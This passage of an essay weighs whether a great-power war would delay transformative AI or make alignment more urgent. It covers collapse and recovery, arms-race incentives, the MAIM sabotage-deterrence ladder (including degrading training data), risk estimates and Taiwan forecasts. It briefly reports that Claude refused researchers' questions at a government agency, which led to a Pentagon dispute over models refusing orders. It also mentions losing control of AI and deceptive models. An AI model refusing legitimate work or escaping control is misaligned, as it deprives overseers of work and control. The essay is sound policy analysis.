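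Bostrom was more confident. He found it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people would survive but could never recover from. But he also noted that every past collapse has been local, so other advanced societies could carry on where the failed ones left off. After a global collapse there might be no such society, and there is no historical example of recovery without one. Vinge listed whether full recovery is possible among the questions nobody knows the answer to.

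Advanced AI would need far more than a basic industrial economy. A society that spends nearly all its labour on growing food has few people to spare for physics, so the survivors would first have to produce a food surplus. They would then need reliable electricity. Jehn cites research which found that long, widespread blackouts are very likely after a nuclear war. Restarting a grid is difficult because power stations need fuel, but the mines and pipelines that supply the fuel need electricity, and so do the factories that make replacement transformers.

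Chips would be harder still. ASML's most advanced lithography machines print circuits on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. They produce this light by firing lasers at tiny drops of molten tin, then focus it with some of the smoothest mirrors ever made. To make chips this way, survivors would need the lasers, the mirrors, very pure silicon and hundreds of chemicals. They could start with older, simpler machines, though. The resulting chips would be slower and use more electricity, but enough of them might still support powerful AI, so AI could return before survivors rebuilt the best pre-war factories.

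A small number of firms also hold much of the necessary skill. Papers and patents describe how a process works in principle, but engineers learn on the job which settings produce good chips and how to diagnose a failed batch. If the experienced staff of ASML and TSMC died, their successors would have to rediscover much of this. An advanced factory also costs tens of billions of dollars, which its owner recovers by selling to customers all over the world. A billion poor people, most of them worried about food, would not buy enough phones and computers to pay for it.

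### What would survive, and for how long

Survivors of a great-power war could restart AI research from published papers. Libraries and private computers all over the world hold copies, so even a very destructive war would probably spare some of them. Survivors who could read them would know which methods had worked and could avoid decades of failed approaches.

Some trained models would probably survive as well. A model's weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without retraining it. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Some developers publish their models' weights, and many people have downloaded them. Companies keep the weights of their private models on far fewer machines, so a war could easily destroy every copy.

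Existing chips would also be useful for a while. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so a town with a few working servers and steady power could use a pre-war model for advice on medicine, farming or engineering. This could speed up recovery, but the servers would wear out and nobody could replace them. Drives fail too, and the model would be lost unless someone had copied it to new ones.

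How much this would help depends on how long the delay lasted. Engineers made the first integrated circuits in the late 1950s and began mass-producing chips with extreme ultraviolet light about sixty years later. If Australia or parts of South America kept their industry running, their engineers might have to repeat much of that work. Even with the old papers, some old machines and perhaps a few colleagues who remembered how the factories had worked, they could plausibly take decades.

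If all the survivors fell back to farming without machines, they would have to repeat most of the industrial development of the past 250 years. They would know that machines and computers were possible, and the ruins would contain a great deal of refined metal, but earlier generations would have used up much of the coal and ore that is easiest to reach. A delay of centuries would then be more likely, and by its end the chips and drives would be useless. Papers would help only if people had kept copying and understanding them.

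The same is true of alignment research. Some of the people who had done it might still be alive to explain it after thirty years, but after three hundred years even a complete solution would be lost unless someone had preserved it.

### Repeated collapse

Both kinds of delay assume that the recovering society would not have another such war before it built AI. Vinge called his scenario of repeated collapse and recovery the "Wheel of Time". He thought huge disasters would happen sooner or later, even with the best planning, because the Earth is unstable and human technology can be terribly destructive. He didn't know how far population and technology would fall each time or how long each cycle would last. He thought people knew almost nothing about such cycles, except that the worst disaster could probably kill everyone.

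In Vernor Vinge's 1999 novel *A Deepness in the Sky*, civilizations repeatedly collapse and rebuild, and archaeologists and people who search through old software have the most lasting importance. Though fictional, this fits the idea that survivors would recover much of their technology from what earlier people left behind.

Such a cycle could keep AI away for ever only if each new civilisation destroyed itself after building weapons capable of doing so but before building transformative AI. The present civilisation has spent more than eighty years in that interval. If, for illustration, the chance of collapse in each such interval were 50 per cent, the probability of three collapses in a row would be 12.5 per cent, and of ten in a row about 0.1 per cent.

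Bostrom made a similar objection to cycles that never end. The cause of the repeated collapses would have to be strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but too weak to kill everyone, and he thought this would take a very finely balanced mechanism. He expected even a cycle lasting many thousands of years to end in extinction, a stable civilisation or a transformed human condition. The objection is weaker if each collapse leaves fewer resources for the next recovery. Later civilisations might then never make advanced chips, and the cycle would become permanent stagnation.

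### Would the second attempt be safer?

If survivors recovered enough to build advanced AI, they might handle it better or worse than people would today. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and William MacAskill and the researcher Haydn Belfield have asked whether a world rebuilt after a catastrophe would have worse values and institutions.

One reason to think war would only postpone the problem is that today's better institutions may owe a lot to luck. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* argued that a nuclear war could disrupt international cooperation and "reroll" some of the good features of modern liberal democracy. It could also lead countries to release biological weapons while making it harder to defend against them. The commenter thought most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons comes from making other dangers worse,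 which people miss if they ask only whether the war itself could kill everyone.

Whether a war is likely to leave better or worse institutions depends on how good today's are compared with the others that might have developed, just as rerolling a die will probably lower a five but raise a two. Someone who values democracy, a free press and open science will expect war to leave worse institutions. Someone who thinks companies and governments are already handling AI recklessly has less to lose, at least where AI is concerned.

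A war might also leave some of these institutions in place. In Xia's largest scenario, Australia and New Zealand, both liberal democracies, are among the countries that do best. They might keep their laws and universities, although they would probably have to cope with large numbers of hungry refugees.

Survivors who had watched one technology destroy most of the world might instead be more cautious, and insist on strict controls before anyone built another dangerous one. There is some precedent for this. After armies used poison gas in the First World War, governments agreed in 1925 to ban its use in war, and in the Second World War the main armies in Europe did not use it against each other on the battlefield. But many governments kept stocks of gas, and that experience did not stop governments from developing the atomic bomb. Survivors of the Second World War founded the United Nations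 in 1945, but the Soviet Union still tested its own atomic bomb four years later.

This suggests that people become wary of the weapon that hurt them, not necessarily of new technology in general. If AI had helped to cause the war, survivors might well treat it as earlier survivors treated gas. If the war had begun over territory, they might see AI mainly as a way to rebuild faster or to defend themselves. Their caution would also have to last until AI returned. Neither side has strong evidence, but the hopeful view is much more plausible if AI returns after thirty years, when many witnesses are still alive, than after three hundred.

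A second attempt at building transformative AI would not have to be much more dangerous than the first to cancel out any benefit of the war. With the invented figures used earlier, people would still build it after the war about 85 per cent of the time. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 10 per cent without a war, and the second attempt were equally dangerous, the war would reduce the overall chance to 8.5 per cent. If worse institutions raised the danger of the second attempt to 12 per cent, the overall chance would be 10.2 per cent.

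### If recovery fails

In the other 15 per cent of cases, nobody would build transformative AI after the war, so misaligned AI could do no harm. In most of those cases, on these figures, people would have died out or never rebuilt, and either outcome is an existential catastrophe. Without modern industry, humanity might survive by farming for thousands of years, and many people might live good lives, but it would have lost most of its potential. It would also be less able to protect itself from natural disasters. Rodriguez treats eventual extinction as a possible result of indefinite stagnation.

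The possibility of such a war makes alignment work slightly less valuable, but it is a much stronger reason to prevent the war. The risk from AI falls from 10 per cent to 8.5 per cent, but the same figures give about an 11 per cent chance that people never recover from the war, which brings the total chance of an existential catastrophe to almost 20 per cent. In those cases, the only reason misaligned AI could no longer destroy humanity's future is that the war had already destroyed most of it.

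## The case that war, or the fear of it, makes alignment more urgent

Survivors of a great-power war might have to solve the alignment problem in worse conditions than today's. Conditions could also worsen long before any fighting, because governments that expect a war might build AI sooner and less carefully. Researchers would then have less time to learn how to control it, which would make alignment more urgent. Alignment would also become more important, because carelessness makes a failure more likely.

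### How rivalry could make AI more dangerous

Governments might start by funding AI as a weapon. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan called winning the race imperative. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite both documents but don't think countries are racing to AGI yet. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, found that the idea of a crash programme had not much influenced American military or industrial policy. A state programme driven by fear of war is therefore still conjecture. Such a programme might not add much money, because powerful companies are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects", according to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. War might change who directs the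 work more than how much of it gets done.

Governments in a hurry could also cut testing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. Katzke and Futerman give a hypothetical example in which American leaders believe that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, and that if they hold back there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will go ahead, even though losing control could mean human extinction.

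History provides some evidence against the claim that rivalry would lead governments to test AI less. Before the first atomic test in 1945, scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead only because calculations suggested that the real risk was lower. But Germany had already surrendered, so the scientists no longer had a close rival. They could also calculate the danger from known physics, which nobody can yet do for the danger of losing control of AI. The claim is still plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly reasoning about incentives.

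Secrecy would make mistakes harder to catch. The Soviet Union obtained key information from the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy. Secrecy like this would be especially bad for alignment, because rivals could steal a design while independent researchers who might have found its faults never saw it. A scientist in Beijing who discovered how to detect a deceptive model might not be allowed to tell anyone in California. It is uncertain how much governments would classify. They could publish safety methods and keep the models secret, though some methods would reveal how the models work.

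There is better evidence that tension damages agreements between rivals. In August 2022 China suspended a hotline with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to reopen it, but they made little use of it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. 80,000 Hours gives two more examples from 2022. China withdrew from climate talks with the United States over Taiwan, and Russian diplomats reportedly hampered efforts to strengthen the treaty against biological weapons after Russia invaded Ukraine. None of these cases involved AI, but in each one a quarrel over territory disrupted cooperation on something else, without any direct fighting between great powers. Rivals can still reach agreements despite tension, though. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting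 missile defences in 1972, during the Cold War.

Armed forces might also give AI systems military authority before anyone knows how reliable they are. 80,000 Hours expects pressure to use AI in nuclear command systems because it processes information faster, although AI can behave unexpectedly in new environments. The closest thing to a real test so far is a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's Claude models available for "all lawful uses", while the company objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which lets it bar the company's products from its own systems and its contractors' work.

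The Pentagon made the designation under two separate laws, and two courts reached different conclusions about it. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that in August a California court ruled that one version was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's products, and by mid-November the company had challenged the Washington ruling.

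*D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one government agency. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a military operation, and the Washington court thought this fear was reasonable. A government that wants obedience this much could press developers to remove the limits they set on their models. It also has a reason to pay for some alignment research, because a commander has no use for a weapon that ignores orders. But making a system do what its makers or users intend doesn't settle who should prevail when they disagree, as they did in this dispute. The case shows that a military may demand fewer restrictions even without a great-power war, though it doesn't show that the Pentagon has handed decisions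 about killing to AI.

If rivalry has these effects, some alignment work should be done early. Researchers can share their results freely before governments classify them. Developers facing a wartime deadline are also more likely to run a safety test that takes a day than one that takes six months, and somebody has to invent the one-day test beforehand. But officials who would accept a 10 per cent risk of losing control might ignore their safety advisers too. The argument is therefore stronger for methods that a hurried developer would use than for alignment research in general.

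### How much risk war adds

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord described great-power war as a risk factor. He guessed that about a tenth of existential risk over the next hundred years would disappear if people knew that the great powers would not fight in that time. Since he put the total risk over that period at one in six, war would account for about 1.7 percentage points of it. This includes catastrophes from AI or engineered diseases that the war, or preparation for it, helped to cause. Ord's figure covers all existential dangers together, so it does not show how much of the war-related risk comes from AI.

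Stephen Clare, the researcher who later wrote 80,000 Hours' profile of great-power conflict, tried in 2022 to trace the separate paths from war to catastrophe. He estimated a 1 to 2 per cent chance of an existential disaster due to great-power war before 2100. Nearly all of it came from new weapons, a category that includes military AI but also biological weapons and inventions nobody has thought of yet. He estimated the chance of each step with and without a war:

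| Step | Without a war | With a war |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody invents a transformative military technology | over 50% | over 50% |
| Somebody uses it | 5–30% | 30–70% |
| Its use causes an existential catastrophe | 0.1–15% | 0.5–25% |

War raises the risk mainly by making people more likely to use the weapons. For example, assume a 50 per cent chance that the weapons are invented. If, without a war, there is a 15 per cent chance that they are then used and a 3 per cent chance that use leads to catastrophe, the overall chance of catastrophe is about 0.2 per cent. If a war raises those two chances to 50 and 5 per cent, the overall chance is 1.25 per cent. With the same 50 per cent chance of invention, other values within Clare's ranges put the overall chance in a world at war anywhere from 0.075 to 8.75 per cent.

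Clare expected some of his estimates in the model to change by a factor of ten with more research, and he reported that several academics he consulted "kind of hated it". They pointed out that it leaves out feedback, such as new weapons raising the tension that led countries to develop them. He also left out the effects of tension without war, because he was too unsure of them. Tension could make countries rush dangerous technologies, but it could also lead them to develop better defences, or to adopt policies different enough that they don't all make the same mistake.

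In his later profile for 80,000 Hours, Clare put the chance that a war seriously damages the long-term future this century at between 0.05 and 2 per cent. This range excludes disasters that war contributes to indirectly, such as when a breakdown in cooperation makes someone more likely to deploy a dangerous AI system by mistake. Clare's work gives reasons to consider war a risk factor, but it does not measure this indirect effect, which matters most to an alignment researcher.

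### How AI progress could cause a war

AI could also make war more likely. Cotton-Barratt's 2024 essay describes two ways AI that speeds up military research could lead to nuclear war. One is fundamental instability, where a government has a rational reason to attack because no peaceful arrangement it can rely on would be better for it. The other is a failure to navigate, where such an arrangement exists but leaders miss it because they are confused, proud or under great stress.

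He based this on work by the political scientist James Fearon, who asked why rational states ever fight when war is so wasteful that some settlement should always leave both sides better off. Fearon answered that states may not trust each other to keep a settlement, may hide their true strength, or may be fighting over something they cannot divide.

Rapid progress in AI would make it especially hard to trust a settlement. Suppose two countries are dividing something worth 100 points, and the weaker has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war but would lose 10 points by fighting, whatever the outcome. Fighting is worth 30 points to the weaker country (0.4 × 100 − 10), so it would accept a share of 35. But if its rival will soon have AI that cuts its chance of winning to 5 per cent, fighting later will be worth −5 points. The rival could then take everything, whatever it promises today. The weaker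 country might therefore attack while it still has a 40 per cent chance.

Faster research would also give states more secrets, so a government could start a war because it wrongly believed that a rival was about to pull ahead. Its leaders would have no similar period to learn from. Cotton-Barratt thought that AI might make war less likely, for example through tools that help people negotiate, but that the uncertainty was itself alarming. Suppose the annual chance of nuclear war is 0.5 per cent, and AI is equally likely to divide it by ten or multiply it by ten. The risk would then be either 0.05 or 5 per cent, which averages about 2.5 per cent, five times the original.

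He thought preventing a failure to navigate would probably be easier than removing fundamental instability. He suggested explaining the situation to decision-makers, encouraging people to see it as a common problem, and agreeing early to share both the power and the economic benefits that come from AI. One reader doubted that changing people's beliefs would achieve much, since similar efforts during pandemics had often failed. The objection is weaker for nuclear war, which depends more on the decisions of a few leaders than on the habits of whole populations.

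Cotton-Barratt also considered whether a nuclear war might help by stopping dangerous AI, and thought it probably would not. He expected that most technology would survive and that the surviving powers would be more fearful and hostile, with more reason to rush to build powerful AI.

Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion about war by starting from what supporters of a race believe. Those supporters assume that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons, and that governments understand this and act rationally to protect themselves. If both assumptions are true, China or Russia would consider an American superintelligence project a threat to its existence, and might decide that a limited attack on data centres or chip factories was less dangerous than waiting for the United States to finish.

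The United States could avoid this danger in only three ways, according to Katzke and Futerman:

- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then they would not be racing to build it, and the United States would have no need to race either.
- It might hide the project. This is unlikely to work, because rivals could observe the enormous data centres and their use of electricity.
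- Its rivals might think that they could win. The race would then be so close that the United States would have no lead to spend on safety.

Spying creates another difficulty, because if rivals can steal the results, the United States gains little by going faster, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about an AI race in which players who fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. This is weak evidence about real governments, since the players don't suffer the consequences of a war.

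The same assumptions make losing control more likely. A country could gain a decisive advantage only if its AI improved too quickly for others to respond, and such rapid improvement would leave very little time to work out how to control it. But Katzke and Futerman do not claim that these assumptions are correct. If AI progress is gradual and spreads between countries, governments have less reason to race or to attack each other. Their argument is therefore much stronger against a deliberate race to superintelligence than against AI progress in general.

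### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang agree that states would attack a rival's project but think the threat could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI when they wrote the proposal. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutually assured destruction. Any state that tries to dominate the world with AI must expect its rivals to disable the project first. They describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

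1. Spies obtain information from AI developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Saboteurs secretly steal model weights, make chips fail more often or degrade training so that the finished AI performs badly.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or their power stations and delete code.
4. Armed forces physically attack data centres or power stations.
5. States attack on a larger scale or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

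Hendrycks and colleagues think this kind of deterrence exists by default because sabotage is fairly easy and protection is very difficult. Nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. If every government understands this, none will try to build superintelligence alone, which will delay its arrival.

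They also say states would have to work to keep the arrangement stable. Each side should know which actions the other considers more serious, so that it doesn't mistake a cyberattack for the start of a war. Companies should build large data centres far from cities. Governments could allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, perhaps using AI inspectors that report only whether a project obeys the rules.

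Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more cautious. They include preventive war among the catastrophic risks of racing to AGI, citing Hendrycks and colleagues' own work. They allow that "perhaps carefully crafted deterrence measures" could be an alternative to racing, but they emphasize cooperation more. Katzke and Futerman, writing before the proposal appeared, had described how the same kind of attack could turn a race into a great-power war. The two groups agree that rivals would be tempted to attack, but disagree about whether that temptation would stop the race or lead to war.

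MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in important ways. Everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion, but experts may disagree about when an AI project has become dangerous enough to justify sabotage. Nuclear deterrence is meant to prevent any attack, whereas under MAIM states are supposed to attack if a project goes too far, and to trust that the victim will not respond with something worse. Chips and training runs also often fail for ordinary reasons, which helps saboteurs hide but could make a government suspect an attack that never happened.

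Sabotage could also make AI less safe. A rival might secretly alter training data only to make a model less capable, but this could also leave the model with faults that its developers did not notice. If deterrence worked perfectly, alignment would become less urgent because researchers would have more time. But Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades, so the work would still have to be done.

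### A decisive lead or a common danger

Some people think that a fast, decisive lead in AI would prevent war, because rivals with no hope of winning would have no reason to fight. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who hoped that a coalition of democracies could use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and create an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union broke up that year, leaving the United States without an equal.

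The early nuclear age gives this view some support. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly, although the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes. In the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not do so. Great powers can let a rival build a powerful weapon without going to war over it. But the American monopoly lasted only four years, and the country behind in an AI race might have more to fear than a country that had not yet built the bomb did, because it could permanently lose the ability to defend itself.

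A decisive lead in AI might keep the peace once a country had it, but the country would first have to move extremely fast and get through the period in which rivals could still stop it. Even if seeking such a lead prevented a war, it would leave less time for alignment, so it does not support the view that war makes alignment less urgent.

The other hope is that governments will cooperate because they all fear the same disaster. Whether this is realistic depends on which outcome each government prefers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that supporters of a race see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman see a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back as long as the other does too. The table gives both papers' illustrative payoffs for one country.

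| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 3 | 10 |
| This country races alone | 4 | 2 |
| This country holds back alone | 0 | 0 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the chance that the other country holds back. In the trust dilemma, holding back is worth 10p on average, while racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better whenever p is more than one ninth, or about 11 per cent. Even imperfect inspections could create that much trust. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back is never better, whatever the value of p.

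The payoffs are invented, so 11 per cent is not a forecast of how much trust is needed. The argument depends on leaders preferring joint restraint to winning, which they would if they thought winning probably meant a war or an AI that nobody could control. A leader who thought alignment was easy might prefer to win, and would then be in a prisoner's dilemma.

In 2026, the United States and China showed that they are willing at least to talk about AI. In September, after prominent people had spent weeks calling for stricter AI rules, the two governments announced a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their announcements, both reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence" and China calls it AI. But the summit in Washington ended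 without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis*.

US and Chinese military officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication. The following week, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the AI dialogue in a speech. He expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Such an exchange would directly help with alignment and is the opposite of what the argument about secrecy predicts. But the countries were still setting up the incident channel, and Bessent warned against illusions about their differences, according to *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), by the Azerbaijani news agency Report.

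On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that, according to the Chinese state news agency, Xi called for the countries to work together to keep AI under human control. This is evidence against the prediction that rivals will rush to give AI military authority. But the commitment is only spoken, and a human who approves targets in a few seconds would satisfy it.

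Other statements from the same week were less encouraging. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump said at a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation "or anything to control or stifle" AI. Bessent also said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a friendly meeting that left major disagreements over chips unresolved, with another meeting expected in Miami in December.

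Even with a working channel, a government could learn of an accident at one of its own companies too late to warn the other side. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main federal agency for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China has stricter rules, including requirements to guard against loss of control, but it divides responsibility among several agencies and has no central institute for AI safety.

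The two countries also started this cooperation while relations were improving, so it shows that a common danger can bring rivals together, but not that it can keep them together in a crisis. China's suspension of the hotline in 2022 is a reason to doubt that it can. If a crisis over Taiwan also ended the AI dialogue, each government would lose a way to explain an AI accident just when the other was most likely to mistake it for an attack.

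## Whether a war is likely to come before transformative AI

A war can make alignment less pressing only if it starts before transformative AI arrives. If the AI comes first, people will have succeeded or failed at aligning it, and a later war cannot give them more time. Anyone who would delay alignment work because of the risk of war therefore needs some idea of which is likely to come first.

### Two competing hazards

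The simplest estimate treats war and transformative AI as events that could each happen at any moment, with yearly hazard rates w and a respectively. In any short period, the chance that one of them happens is proportional to w + a, and war contributes w of that. The chance that war comes first is therefore w/(w + a).

Forecasters usually give a median date for AI, the year by which they think the chance of its arrival reaches 50 per cent. If the hazard rate is a constant a, the chance that AI has not arrived after t years is e^(−at). This chance is one half at the median wait, so a is ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by the median wait in years.

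The table shows the results if the hazard rate for war is 2 per cent a year, which is roughly the historical average.

| Median wait for transformative AI | Yearly AI hazard | Chance that war comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 23.1% | 8% |
| 10 years | 6.9% | 22% |
| 24 years | 2.9% | 41% |

Two people can therefore agree about the danger of war and still disagree about how much it should affect alignment work. For someone who expects transformative AI around 2050, war is five times as likely to come first as it is for someone who expects transformative AI in 2029.

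The median wait used in the formula has to be calculated as if there will be no war. If a forecaster has already chosen a later date to allow for a war, using that date counts the war twice.

### Why the hazards are not constant

With a median wait of ten years, the formula implies a 7 per cent chance that transformative AI arrives in the first year. Few people who expect it in ten years would accept that, but the error makes little difference to the chance of a war coming first. If AI were certain to arrive after exactly ten years, the chance of a war before then would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18 per cent instead of 22. For waits of exactly 3 and 24 years, it would be 6 and 38 per cent.

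Changes in the danger of war over time matter more. Suppose the hazard rate for war is 5 per cent a year for the next four years, because of Taiwan, and 1 per cent a year after that. The chance that war comes first is then 13 per cent if the median wait for transformative AI is 3 years, 24 per cent if it is 10 years and 36 per cent if it is 24 years. This gives people who expect AI soon more reason to think about war than a steady 2 per cent rate would, and people who expect it late slightly less.

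The formula also assumes that the two hazards are independent, but progress in AI could provoke a war. Suppose the hazard rate for war is 2 per cent a year until the last two years before transformative AI, when it rises to 10 per cent. If AI is due in exactly ten years, the chance of an earlier war is 31 per cent, compared with 18 per cent if the rate stays at 2 per cent throughout. If AI is due in three years, the chance is 21 per cent instead of 6 per cent. So people with short timelines can't dismiss war because there is little time for one to break out, though a war in those last two years may not delay AI much.

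### How often great powers fight

Great powers have fought each other about twice a century over the past 500 years, according to Stephen Clare's profile for 80,000 Hours. That rate is the source of the 2 per cent figure. If it continued, the chance of at least one such war in the next 80 years would be about 80 per cent.

The main objection is that the great powers have not fought a war like the Second World War for about 80 years. Clare lists several reasons why war might have become rarer. Nuclear weapons make it far more destructive. Democracies almost never fight each other, and about half of all countries are now democracies, up from under a tenth in 1945. The value of world exports grew almost thirtyfold between 1950 and 2014, so countries have more trade to lose. International bodies such as the United Nations give governments a place to negotiate. The point about democracy is the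 least relevant here, because neither China nor Russia is a democracy.

The long peace might also be luck. If the chance of war is 2 per cent a year, there is a 20 per cent chance of 80 years without one, which Clare points out is not very low. He describes a near miss during the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, when an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace because its pilot made a navigation error. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters with nuclear weapons took off to protect it. The pilot turned back before the two sides met. The length of the peace also depends on what counts as a great-power war, since American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea until 1953.

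A person can give weight to both explanations, in which case the peace is a good reason to estimate a hazard rate below 2 per cent a year, but not one close to zero. Suppose someone gives even odds to two hypotheses: that the rate is still 2 per cent, and that it fell to 0.25 per cent after 1945 (an invented figure). The chance of 80 peaceful years is 82 per cent under the second hypothesis, about four times as high as under the first. The peace should therefore lower this person's probability for the first hypothesis to about 20 per cent, which makes their average hazard rate about 0.6 per cent a year. Someone who started out 80 per cent confident that nothing had changed would end up at about 1.1 per cent.

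Most forecasters give similar probabilities. The table lists estimates from the 80,000 Hours profile, nearly all from 2023, with the constant hazard rate each implies.

| Forecast | Chance | Yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Some great-power war before 2050 (Clare) | about 33% | 1.5% |
| Major great-power war by 2100 (Clare) | 45% | 0.8% |
| World war with over 10 million deaths before 2050 (Metaculus) | 20% | 0.8% |
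| War between two of the ten biggest military spenders by 2048 (Metaculus) | 50% | 2.8% |
| US–China war before 2035 | 17% | 1.6% |
| China–India war before 2035 | 19% | 1.8% |
| US–Russia war with at least 1,000 battle deaths before 2050 | 20% | 0.8% |

The highest figure comes from a loose definition, which counts any conflict between two of the ten biggest military spenders that the media describe as a war. Few people would call some of those ten countries great powers. The figures for pairs of countries add up to over 4 per cent a year, but this overstates the chance of a war because the same crisis could start more than one. A border war between China and India might also not affect the AI industry. About 2 per cent a year is a reasonable, slightly high estimate for any great-power war, and 1 per cent is better for a very large one.

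### Invasion, blockade and war between the United States and China

A conflict over Taiwan could disrupt the chip supply without becoming a great-power war. Forecasts for Taiwan cover at least three different events, whose probabilities differ too much to be used interchangeably.

The best-known forecasts concern a full-scale Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Manifold's play-money market, *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?*, stood at 32 per cent in May 2026. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* gives earlier traders' estimates of about 37 per cent before 2030 and 22 per cent by the end of 2027. On Polymarket, where people bet real money, the chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 was 15.5 per cent in mid-June 2026, according to TradingPedia's *Crude Falls as Iran Peace Hopes Grow, Taiwan in Focus* (2026). It had fallen to 13 per cent by late July,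 according to Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?*

These odds should have fallen even if nobody thought the monthly risk had changed, because less time remained before each deadline. A 13 per cent chance over 17 months is still about 10 per cent a year.

Forecasters on Metaculus have been more sceptical. In November 2025, they gave a 10 per cent chance of an invasion before 2028, or about 5 per cent a year, in response to *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022). There are reasons to prefer their lower number. A trader who bets against an invasion on Polymarket has to tie up money until the end of 2027 for a small profit, so few people bother to correct a price that is a little too high. The market was also quiet, with only about $16,000 changing hands in the day before Orrery recorded the price.

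Statements by officials and analysts also suggest that an invasion of Taiwan in 2027 is unlikely. That year became prominent partly because William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in 2023 that Xi Jinping had told his army to be ready by 2027 to invade successfully. Burns added that this did not mean an attack would come that year. ICDS (2026), an Estonian defence research institute, argued in March that the danger had recently fallen because of a leadership crisis in the Chinese army and changes in Taiwan's politics. It expected no attack in 2027 or 2028, and perhaps none in 2029. The Sharp Take, a website that discusses the betting odds, reports that US intelligence agencies judged in the same month that Chinese leaders did not plan to invade by 2027 and preferred to achieve unification by coercion.

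But a crisis could still lead to war even if leaders have no plan to invade. The danger could also change suddenly. In the comments on *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, one person noted that Taiwan had a secret nuclear programme until the 1980s and might deter an invasion by reviving it. Another replied that trying this would make war very likely.

China's preference for coercion makes a blockade more likely than an invasion. A blockade would stop all ships and aircraft going to or from Taiwan, whereas a quarantine would stop only those China suspected of carrying forbidden goods. *Blockade*, by the Australian defence research institute ASPI, reports that the Chinese navy needed four days to surround the island during exercises in 2022, two days in 2023 and one in 2024. China could enforce a blockade without firing, though its military writers treat force as part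 of a blockade.

In mid-2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan before the following years?* (2023) gave a blockade a 40 per cent chance before 2030 and a 70 per cent chance before 2035, or about 12 per cent a year. Only 90 people had taken part, compared with 886 for the invasion question.

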